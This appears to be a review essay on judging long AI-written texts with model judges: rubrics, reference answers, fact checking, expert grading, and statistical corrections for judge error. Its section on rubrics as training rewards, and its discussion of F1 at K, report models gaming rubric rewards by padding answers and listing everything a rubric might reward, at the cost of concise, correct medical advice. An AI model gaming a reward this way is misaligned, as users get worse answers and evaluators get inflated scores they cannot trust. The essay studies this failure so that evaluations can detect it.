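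In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) have a model write five criteria for each of 1,239 prompts, which range from legal opinions to novels. Each criterion has a name, a description and an explanation of what different scores mean. The final score is the average over the five. To see whether prompt-specific criteria help, they had five trained annotators compare pairs of texts for 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and checked how often each model judge agreed with the annotators.

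| Criteria given to the judge | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all prompts | 69% | 65% |
| Same within each domain | 40% | 59% |
| Written for each prompt | 79% | 87% |

Surprisingly, the expert-designed domain criteria in the second row did worse than the general ones. Wu, Mei and colleagues attribute this to the variety within domains such as "literature and art", which includes many kinds of writing. Criteria that are specific but wrong for the task may be worse than vague ones. The comparison doesn't include a judge without criteria, so it is stronger evidence for specific rubrics over general ones than for rubrics over overall verdicts.

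Running a large judge on every criterion is expensive, so Wu, Mei and colleagues also trained a small one, which they call a critic. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used 50,000 graded examples. The critic agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, a rate between those of the two larger judges. The researchers report capping its input at 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, which is a worrying limit for long texts. They don't explain how the critic grades a report several times that length.

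*Autorubric* (2026) is an open-source tool meant to make such choices standard practice. By default, it uses an analytic rubric, with a separate verdict on each criterion, and grades each text on its own without a reference, although users can supply one. Criteria can be yes-or-no, graded, or a choice between unordered categories, such as whether a reply to a complaint apologises, explains or deflects. The tool can also combine several judges, show a judge examples of graded texts, and measure how consistent the verdicts are. These defaults are a reasonable starting point, except for factual criteria such as the cost of the sea wall, where a reference helps.

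### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Reinforcement learning had worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer and reward the model for correct ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how rubrics extended the method to tasks that have no answer key. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a judge scores them using the prompt's rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, a model trained this way scored 35.9%. A model trained with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer.

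A model trained with a rubric learns to earn points, which it can do without giving better answers. Covering many of the physicians' criteria is a sign of quality in an ordinary answer, but after rubric training it may only show that the model has learned to mention everything a rubric might include.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having three leading models judge a medical model's answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point after training, while conciseness fell by almost three and factual correctness by nearly one. In the rubrics the researchers examined, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding more carried little risk of a lower score. *Intra-Rubric Reward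 Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off within the rubric itself, where some aspects of quality fell as the total score rose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly a benchmark score can mislead. Rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text. A model judge did this grading, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but judges from two model families, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

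Adding up the points for each criterion caused much of the damage. When the judge read the same criteria as a list and gave one score for the whole answer, the trained model reached 36.7 on the consensus criteria instead of 26.0, and its HealthBench score was higher too. This complicates the advice to grade criteria separately. Doing so may give more accurate verdicts, but their sum is a poor target for training.

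The harm also depends on the kind of text. On the same study's writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time when they judged without a rubric. So rubric training can produce real improvements, but a higher rubric score alone doesn't show that it has. Anyone comparing two models' HealthBench scores needs to know whether the developers trained either model on similar rubrics. If so, they should also have a judge compare the answers without the rubric.

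## The case for giving the judge a reference or checking facts

A criterion such as "states the correct cost of the sea wall" is no use if the judge doesn't have the correct figure. Overall verdicts have the same weakness, as GPT-4 showed when it praised the mistaken answer about bond purchases. A model that would get a question wrong will probably mark the same mistake as correct in another model's answer, and a rubric of general criteria won't supply the missing facts. The judge therefore needs something to compare the text with, such as an expert's answer, the source that the text summarises, or search results on each claim.

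Recognising a right answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Remeli and Hardt's small judge ranked models fairly well on SimpleQA, although it could answer few of the questions itself. But a judge can rank models well and still get many individual verdicts wrong, and someone who wants to rely on a particular report needs the verdict on that report to be right.

### Judging with a reference answer

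With a reference in the prompt, a judge still has to read carefully, but it no longer has to know the subject.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much giving a model judge a reference matters. Finance professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 difficult business and finance questions with long-form answers. They then marked 1,200 model answers to these questions and to hard questions from MT-Bench as correct or incorrect. Without a reference, model judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Average agreement over all questions hides this if the judge can answer most of them.

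Giving the judges an expert's answer largely fixed the problem, but the quality of the reference mattered. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A judge most needs a reference on questions it can't answer correctly, but a reference it writes itself helps least on those questions because that reference is wrong too.

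More capable judges still have this problem. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They computed the right answers from 45,441 experimental records, so the answer key didn't depend on opinion. Three judges graded 4,530 short answers using the key, passages from the scientific literature, or neither. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the truth.

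| Judge | With the answer key | With retrieved passages | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The passages barely helped Opus, since it couldn't work out the median of hundreds of devices from eight passages. Without a reference or passages, both Qwen judges gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. These questions suit references unusually well, because each has one computed answer that few people would know.

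A reference from a stronger model can also help. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 judges reference answers from GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of them. The judges' average accuracy at picking the answer humans preferred from a pair rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Weak judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. The instructions also mattered, since an older prompt that included the same references but said little about how to use them reached only 74.0%. Most of this evidence comes from fairly short answers, so it doesn't settle how much a reference helps with a 5,000-word report.

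If the reference is wrong, a judge that trusts it will be wrong too. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) shows this for the values that models pass to software tools. When the researchers changed the correct value in the reference to a wrong one, judges on two benchmarks accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often.

Some judges make the opposite mistake and ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with unrelated wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference anyway. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept relying on its prior knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. An evaluator wants the judge to follow the reference when the facts have changed since the judge was trained, but this also means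 better judges may be more exposed to bad references.

### Scoring a report against another report

A research report has no single right answer, so DeepResearch Bench, which Du, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a second report as a yardstick. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, describe its scoring method, called RACE. For each task, the judge sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, then writes detailed, weighted criteria for each. It scores both the report and the reference report against these criteria and adds up each report's weighted marks. The final score is

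score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

A report as good as the reference scores 0.50, usually shown as 50. In one example, about how the wealthiest governments invest, one report scored 55.34 and another 47.98. These scores imply that the first report's total was about 24% above the reference's and the second's about 8% below. The formula keeps most scores close to 50. Even a report with a perfect 10 scores only 55.6 if the reference has 8.

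A weak reference inflates the score. A report with a total of 7.5 scores 50 against an equally good reference but 60 against one with a total of 5. On a single task this doesn't change the ranking of the systems, because they are all compared with the same reference. But a very weak reference also narrows the gaps between their scores. Totals of 6 and 8 become 46 and 53 against a reference with a total of 7, and 75 and 80 against one with a total of 2. The task then raises every system's average but does less to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

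The references also come from a model. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), the recommended setup uses reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research as references and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. A score above 50 therefore means that the judge rated a report above one from a research system in its own model family, which doesn't show that the report meets an expert standard. RACE doesn't solve the problem of a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge either, because the procedure won't reveal a factual error that the judge and the reference share.

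Wu and colleagues tested RACE on their 119 controlled revisions, where the judge had to decide whether each edit made a report better, worse or neither. It was right 41.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It correctly identified 20 of the 40 edits that made a report worse, but only 12 of the 40 that made one better. So a difference of a point or two between reports is weak evidence that one is better, although averages over many tasks should be more reliable.

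*Deep-Reporter* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which a system meets or exceeds a reference that experts have refined, instead of using the ratio. This share is easier to interpret, but a report that falls just short of the reference counts the same as a terrible one.

DeepResearch Bench checks citations separately. A model extracts each claim and the web page cited for it, a program fetches the page, and a judge decides whether the page supports the claim. This gives the share of citations that support their claims and the average number of supported citations per task. Checking only that a source exists would miss citations that don't support their claims. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions, nearly all the citations led to real papers, but 15.9% of those papers didn't support the claim. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may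 support the claim in their full text.

### Checking claims one at a time

Citation checks skip uncited claims and accept claims that rest on outdated sources. Checking each claim against independent evidence avoids both problems.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the best-known method, FActScore, in 2023. They had models write biographies, then split each one into short claims with one piece of information each. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. The score measures only precision, so a model can do well by writing very little.

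Wei, Yang and colleagues extended the idea beyond biographies in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE, has a language model do the following:

1. Split the answer into individual claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Discard claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Search Google for evidence on each remaining claim, and decide whether the results support it.

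SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76.

They also introduced F1 at K, which rewards an answer for containing enough facts as well as for getting them right. K is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. Suppose an answer has 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and recall is 40/64, or 0.625. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625), or 0.70. An answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.14.

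The measure has an awkward side effect. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1 at K = 2 × supported / (supported + unsupported + K)

If the answer above gains 40 more claims and half of them are unsupported, precision drops to 0.67 but F1 rises to 0.78. Any batch of extra claims raises this answer's score if more than about 35% of them are supported and the total number of supported claims stays within K. A model trained on F1 at K could therefore learn to pad its answers with guesses. Recall also counts all facts equally, so an answer about a drug can reach a recall of 1 without mentioning the drug's most dangerous side effect.

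Later work has mostly tried to make claim checking more accurate or more efficient. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting sentences can change their meaning or remove context the checker needs. Its system checks simple sentences whole and splits only the complex ones. The severity of the problem probably depends on the text and on the model that splits it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 claims from 15 answers and found only one that misstated the original, plus 13 that made no sense without their context.

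Research reports are harder to check than biographies, because one sentence may combine the results of several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about them. On the paper's own benchmark, the agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, which relies on short search snippets.

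### Good texts that don't match the reference

A judge that compares a text with a reference may mistake a difference for a fault, as it could with the two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this by having a judge look for errors in news summaries and in answers to factual questions, while varying the material it compared them with. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

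| What the judge had besides the text | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| A reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For questions with one right answer, the reference helped more than anything else. For summaries, the reference was useless alone, and adding it to the source article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the article, and 70% when it also had the reference summary. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated a sentence as unsupported when the reference omitted its point, even if the article contained it. The experiment used one judge and one set of summaries, but the explanation would apply to most long texts.

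One remedy is to give the judge the source instead of a model answer. Another is to tell it that a text can be better than the reference. The scoring guide in *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, gives the reference 4 out of 5, so a better text can score 5. By contrast, the prompt that worked best for Shi and colleagues discourages content that goes beyond the reference. That rule makes sense for short instructions, but it would penalise a report for an insight that the reference's author missed.

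Stories are harder to judge this way because search results can't confirm what an invented character did, and a reference story is only one of countless good ones. A story can still serve as its own reference, since a judge can check later scenes against earlier ones. This would catch inconsistencies, such as a character who sits down in a booth and later falls out of a chair, but it wouldn't show whether the story is any good. Supporters of references should probably concede that other methods are better for most fiction.

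A report can also be badly argued even when every fact in it is correct. Suppose a report correctly states that a town's population is growing, that sea levels are rising and that a neighbouring town built a sea wall, then concludes that this town needs one too. A fact checker would pass all three claims, but the report never shows that the town floods. Even strong judges can miss such gaps. When Zhao and colleagues removed links from arguments, o3 was unusually likely to prefer the damaged version, perhaps because it filled in the missing step itself.

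Most supporters of fact checking accept this and use fact checking as one part of a score. *ICBCBench* (2026), which covers financial reports, gives 80% of the weight to an expert rubric, 10% to whether citations support the claims and 10% to the quality of the sources. That may be too little weight for citations, because a report whose citations are all false loses only 10 points out of 100 unless the rubric also penalizes them. Human preferences are a poor guide to the right weight. Wu and colleagues' method matched people's choices equally often with and without the results of its fact checks, perhaps because readers comparing two long reports rarely check the sources.

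Fact checking also needs someone to settle what is true, and specialists find this difficult. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news answers had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. They could reasonably differ, for instance, on whether the evidence supported a claim about what "most states" say. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right when working alone and 90.9% right after four rounds of reviewing evidence that AI agents had found.

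## The case for human experts as the standard

A report on whether to build a sea wall succeeds if it helps the town's council and engineers make a sound decision. If quality means usefulness to competent readers, a score should measure those readers' judgment. A model judge can only estimate that judgment, as a poll estimates an election result.

The other methods also rely on people. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, finance professionals wrote the references for BFF-Bench, and people came to trust GPT-4's overall verdicts because they matched human votes. If reports scored well on a rubric but every engineer found them useless, it would make sense to rewrite the rubric.

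Human readers make mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on pairs of long factual answers, model judges with fact-checking tools matched the known right verdicts more often than human annotators did. Expertise alone doesn't solve this, since the PhD-level specialists who worked with Huang and colleagues got only 60.8% of hidden claims right without help. The standard therefore has to be the verdict that a competent reader would reach with enough time and access to the sources, not an expert's first impression, and that verdict is expensive to obtain.

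### How expert grading works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an unusually thorough exercise of this kind run at OpenAI, compared models with professionals from 44 occupations on work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

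Graders received a task, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, although ranking several pieces together saves some time. The graders' reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions.

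Graders shouldn't know who wrote a text, because knowing can change the criteria they apply. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers who learned that they had preferred an AI-written text started to question their own ideas of good writing. But hiding the author rarely works completely. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some graders could probably guess which model wrote a text.

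Experts checking a model judge should grade the answers before seeing its verdict. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with business school grading experience wrote their own checklists and graded each answer before seeing the automated rubric or score. They often differed on how much partial credit an answer deserved. Seeing the automated score first might have hidden that disagreement by moving their grades towards the same number.

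Long reports also take a lot of expert time. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts to rank research reports, mostly on computer science, in sets of three. Ranking a set took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes if the expert also assessed relevance, coverage and citations separately. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets, which cost roughly $10,000 at about $31 an hour.

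Crowd votes are much cheaper than expert judgments. Visitors to Arena choose their own questions, nobody checks their knowledge of the subject, and a vote may take a few seconds. LitBench, a test for judges of fiction, takes its labels from Reddit upvotes. Such votes show what many people like, but they are a poor way to find contradictions between distant sections of a report. Developers also pay people to compare answers, as OpenAI did when it tested safe-completions, a form of safety training that aims for safe, helpful answers instead of flat refusals.

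Surge AI built Hemingway-bench to replace quick votes on writing with careful comparisons by skilled writers. Surge sells this kind of grading, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that crowds and model judges aren't good enough. Still, its point that hurried voters miss some faults is fair.

### How far experts agree with one another

If experts set the standard, it matters whether they agree with each other, and their agreement depends heavily on what they have to decide. *MKA* (2026) measured agreement on pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured it on criteria for medical answers. For fiction, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained writers with general readers.

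| What the graders decided | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether professional work meets a criterion (*MKA*) | Specialists | 99.8% |
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | Physicians | Kappa 0.81 |
| Which piece of professional work is better (*GDPval*) | Professionals | 71% |
| Which research report is better (Hwang and colleagues) | Mostly computer scientists | 55% |
| Which fiction excerpt is better written (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Trained writers | Kappa 0.41 |
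| The same excerpts | General readers | Kappa 0.08 |

The percentages and kappas aren't on the same scale, but narrow questions produce more agreement than broad ones. Even narrow questions can be hard when they require interpretation. In the medical study, individual physicians' kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 on criteria about how an answer applied its evidence. Agreement that a report meets a criterion also doesn't show that the criterion matters.

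The 55% agreement between experts on research reports partly reflects strict counting. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, and the figure rose to 82.9% when they relaxed this rule. Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Several of the six were similar in quality, and experts agreed much more often on three that were clearly good, average and poor. Hwang and colleagues list other research report benchmarks with expert agreement between 68% and 84%, but those compared fewer systems.

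Some of the disagreement comes from experts valuing different qualities rather than from careless reading. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with their marks for separate qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave far more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Both are reasonable ways to judge a report, but an average of the two may not reflect either expert's judgment.

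The choice of readers can change which fiction is judged better. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, and three AI models, for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them, and no writer judged their own work. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers preferred the AI excerpt for quality about 27% of the time, by the study's odds ratios, while the general readers preferred it about 57% of the time.

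*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with the same split. Literary experts preferred human texts in both studies where they were the judges, and average readers preferred AI texts in the two where they judged. But the experts aren't simply hostile to AI writing. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's books, the expert writers preferred its excerpts for quality 58% of the time, compared with 70% for general readers.

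The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* rejects human ratings for creative writing altogether. It argues that they are slow and expensive, that raters increasingly cheat by using AI, and that pooling everyone's votes rewards text that offends nobody. The last objection is the most serious, but it applies more to pooling than to human judgment. An evaluator can report results separately for each group of readers, or recruit graders who resemble the people the text is for. Evaluations would then reflect the different standards that literary magazines and mass-market publishers already have.

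### The best score a judge can reach

If experts disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them. A judge can still score higher than the rate at which two experts agree, although people often treat that rate as the maximum.

Suppose one of two texts really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

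agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

For the 71% in *GDPval*, a is about 0.82, so a perfect judge would match a single expert about 82% of the time. It would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person.

By the same reasoning, a small gap in agreement can correspond to a larger gap in accuracy. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. Under these assumptions, the grader picked the better work about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert.

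In the clinical reasoning study, the automated grader had a kappa of 0.86 with the majority of three physicians, while each physician averaged 0.81 against a standard based on the other two. The study warns against concluding that the machine grades better, since its advantage came on criteria that physicians found ambiguous. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians had a balanced F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final verdicts, reached after a review settled their differences. The same two physicians contributed to those verdicts, which raises the last two figures.

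A judge can also match the human level easily when humans barely agree with one another. The general readers of fiction had a kappa of only 0.08 with one another, so a judge that flipped a coin, with an expected kappa of 0, would come close to the human level. It helps to compare a judge with the human level separately for each kind of question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges' agreement with people on cultural questions reached 88% of the human level for task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

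### Correcting the judge with a few expert labels

Experts can't read 10,000 reports, but they can read 200 and use the results to correct a model judge's verdicts on the rest. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good texts, the judge's pass rate p is

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

so

θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6

If the judge passes 66% of the texts, the true rate is 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. In a batch of 1,000 texts, for example, the judge would pass 540 of the 600 good ones and 120 of the 400 bad ones, which makes 660, or 66%.

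In general, if the judge passes a share s of good texts and a share f of bad ones,

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and use the same error rates as the example. With this judge, the raw pass rate is too high for any model whose true rate is below 75% and too low for any model above it. The raw rate also understates the differences between models. If 50% of one model's texts are good and 70% of another's, the judge passes 60% and 72%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 12.

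Dividing by s − f also magnifies errors in p, s and f. If a judge passes 55% of good texts and 45% of bad ones, a one-point increase in the pass rate raises the corrected figure by ten points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without using the two error rates. Experts grade a random sample, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's average on that sample differs from theirs. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 reports. Experts grade 200 more from the same batch and pass 61% of them, while the judge passes 67% of those 200. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole batch is 66 − 6, or 60%. The method also works with marks out of 10.

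A tuned version decides how much to trust the judge:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, whose estimate is 61 + (66 − 67), or 60%. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts and gives the experts' 61%. If the judge's verdicts barely predict the experts', the best λ is close to 0, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

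*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of each method. The table applies the paper's formulas to 10,000 judged texts and 200 expert labels, assuming that 60% of texts are good and that the judge passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 66% | 0.9 |
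| Experts' 200 labels alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| Correction with two error rates | 60% | 8.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 5.9 |
| Tuned version | 60% | 5.4 |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. The correction with two error rates is accurate, but less precise than using the 200 labels alone. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Its method, which also uses two error rates, beats human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

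With the tuned version, 200 labels are as useful as about 320. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing two systems when the judged set is large. The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's, so a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the labels and a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%. In the paper's machine translation tests, 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

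A weak model judge adds little to what human votes already provide. Chen and colleagues tried to recover win rates from Arena votes using about 45 human votes per pair of models, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction with two error rates. But the 45 human votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points.

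Prediction-powered inference has its own weakness because it needs the experts' sample to resemble the texts under evaluation. Suppose experts had graded an older batch in which only 30% of the texts were good. The judge would have passed 48% of that batch, 18 points too many, and subtracting 18 points from the current batch's 66% pass rate gives 48% instead of 60%. The correction with two error rates still gives 60%, as Lee and colleagues point out, provided the judge's error rates on good and bad texts are each the same in both batches.

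That condition can fail when the texts come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but uncorrected scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap between s and f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

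Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or treats the models differently. All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. For fiction, an evaluator would first have to decide whether to use labels from trained writers or general readers, because the choice could change which models the corrected scores favour.

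## Do model judges agree with experts on long documents?

Most tests of model judges have used answers of a few hundred tokens. On MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when judging replies to chat questions. A judge could do well on such replies and still miss omissions in a 7,000-word report, or contradictions between passages that are far apart.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets whose outputs average about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words. The paper tests eight judge configurations in four settings, with and without references and rubrics. The best accuracy was 0.674 and the mean was only 0.564.

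Judges did better on tasks that gave them something definite to check the text against. Longer texts weren't always harder to judge, but the datasets differ in task as well as length. The creative-writing part has 263 pairs of texts with a median of about 2,179 tokens, far below the benchmark's average, and creative writing offers little to check against. Comparing the datasets therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the task.

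Some errors were large. One judge gave a report 9.26, while human graders gave it 5.87. A single case doesn't show how often such large errors occur, but a developer who released every report the judge scored above 8 would have released this one.

LongJudgeBench counts exact ties as agreement, so random guessing wouldn't score 0.5 on every dataset, and an average of 0.564 isn't simply six points better than guessing. It also counts failed judgments, including refusals to grade, as errors. If a judge is right on 70% of the comparisons it completes but fails to complete one in ten, its accuracy is 63%. This measure suits someone who needs a verdict on every text, but it understates the judge's accuracy on the comparisons it completes. Stronger judges than the ones tested are also now available.

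### Stories and other creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of creative writing on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. It excludes stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals, and it is balanced so that longer stories don't win more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained for the task, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Judges trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%, while two small models without this training reached only 58% and 60%.

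The trained judges may mostly have learned what Reddit users like. On five other tests of writing quality, the best judge scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and used the trained judge to pick the best and worst of 64 stories for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it picked as best only 56.4% of the time, which is weak for a comparison between its top and bottom picks. The Reddit stories also average only 550 words, so even the 73% is weak evidence of how well the judges would do on long fiction.

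*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. To remove easy clues about which text was better, the researchers discarded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and avoided pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators graded the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. The remaining pairs were therefore fairly clear cases for trained people, but 14 untrained model judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

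The table shows how often some of them chose the annotators' preferred text. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is a small reward model.

| Judge | English pairs | Chinese pairs | Best English genre | Worst English genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% | Poetry, 92.0% | Role-playing, 65.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% | Promotional, 74.5% | Scripts, 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% | Poetry, 80.0% | Scripts, 34.8% |
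| Claude Opus 4 | 61.0% | 56.0% | Functional, 65.7% | Scripts, 43.5% |
| o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% | Poetry, 72.0% | Scripts, 21.7% |

Thirteen of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on English scripts. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 pairs, so the exact figures mean little, but the judges may share preferences that differ from the annotators'. o3 scored 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low to be explained by guessing. Unless many of its replies were unusable, it must have tended to choose the texts that annotators liked less.

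Ying and colleagues suggest that the best reward model was so accurate because it writes out its reasoning first. I doubt this explains much, because two related reward models also reason first and reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and o3 also reasons at length. In *LitBench*, adding written reasons to a trained judge lowered its accuracy to 72%. The length matching in WritingPreferenceBench looks looser than intended, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

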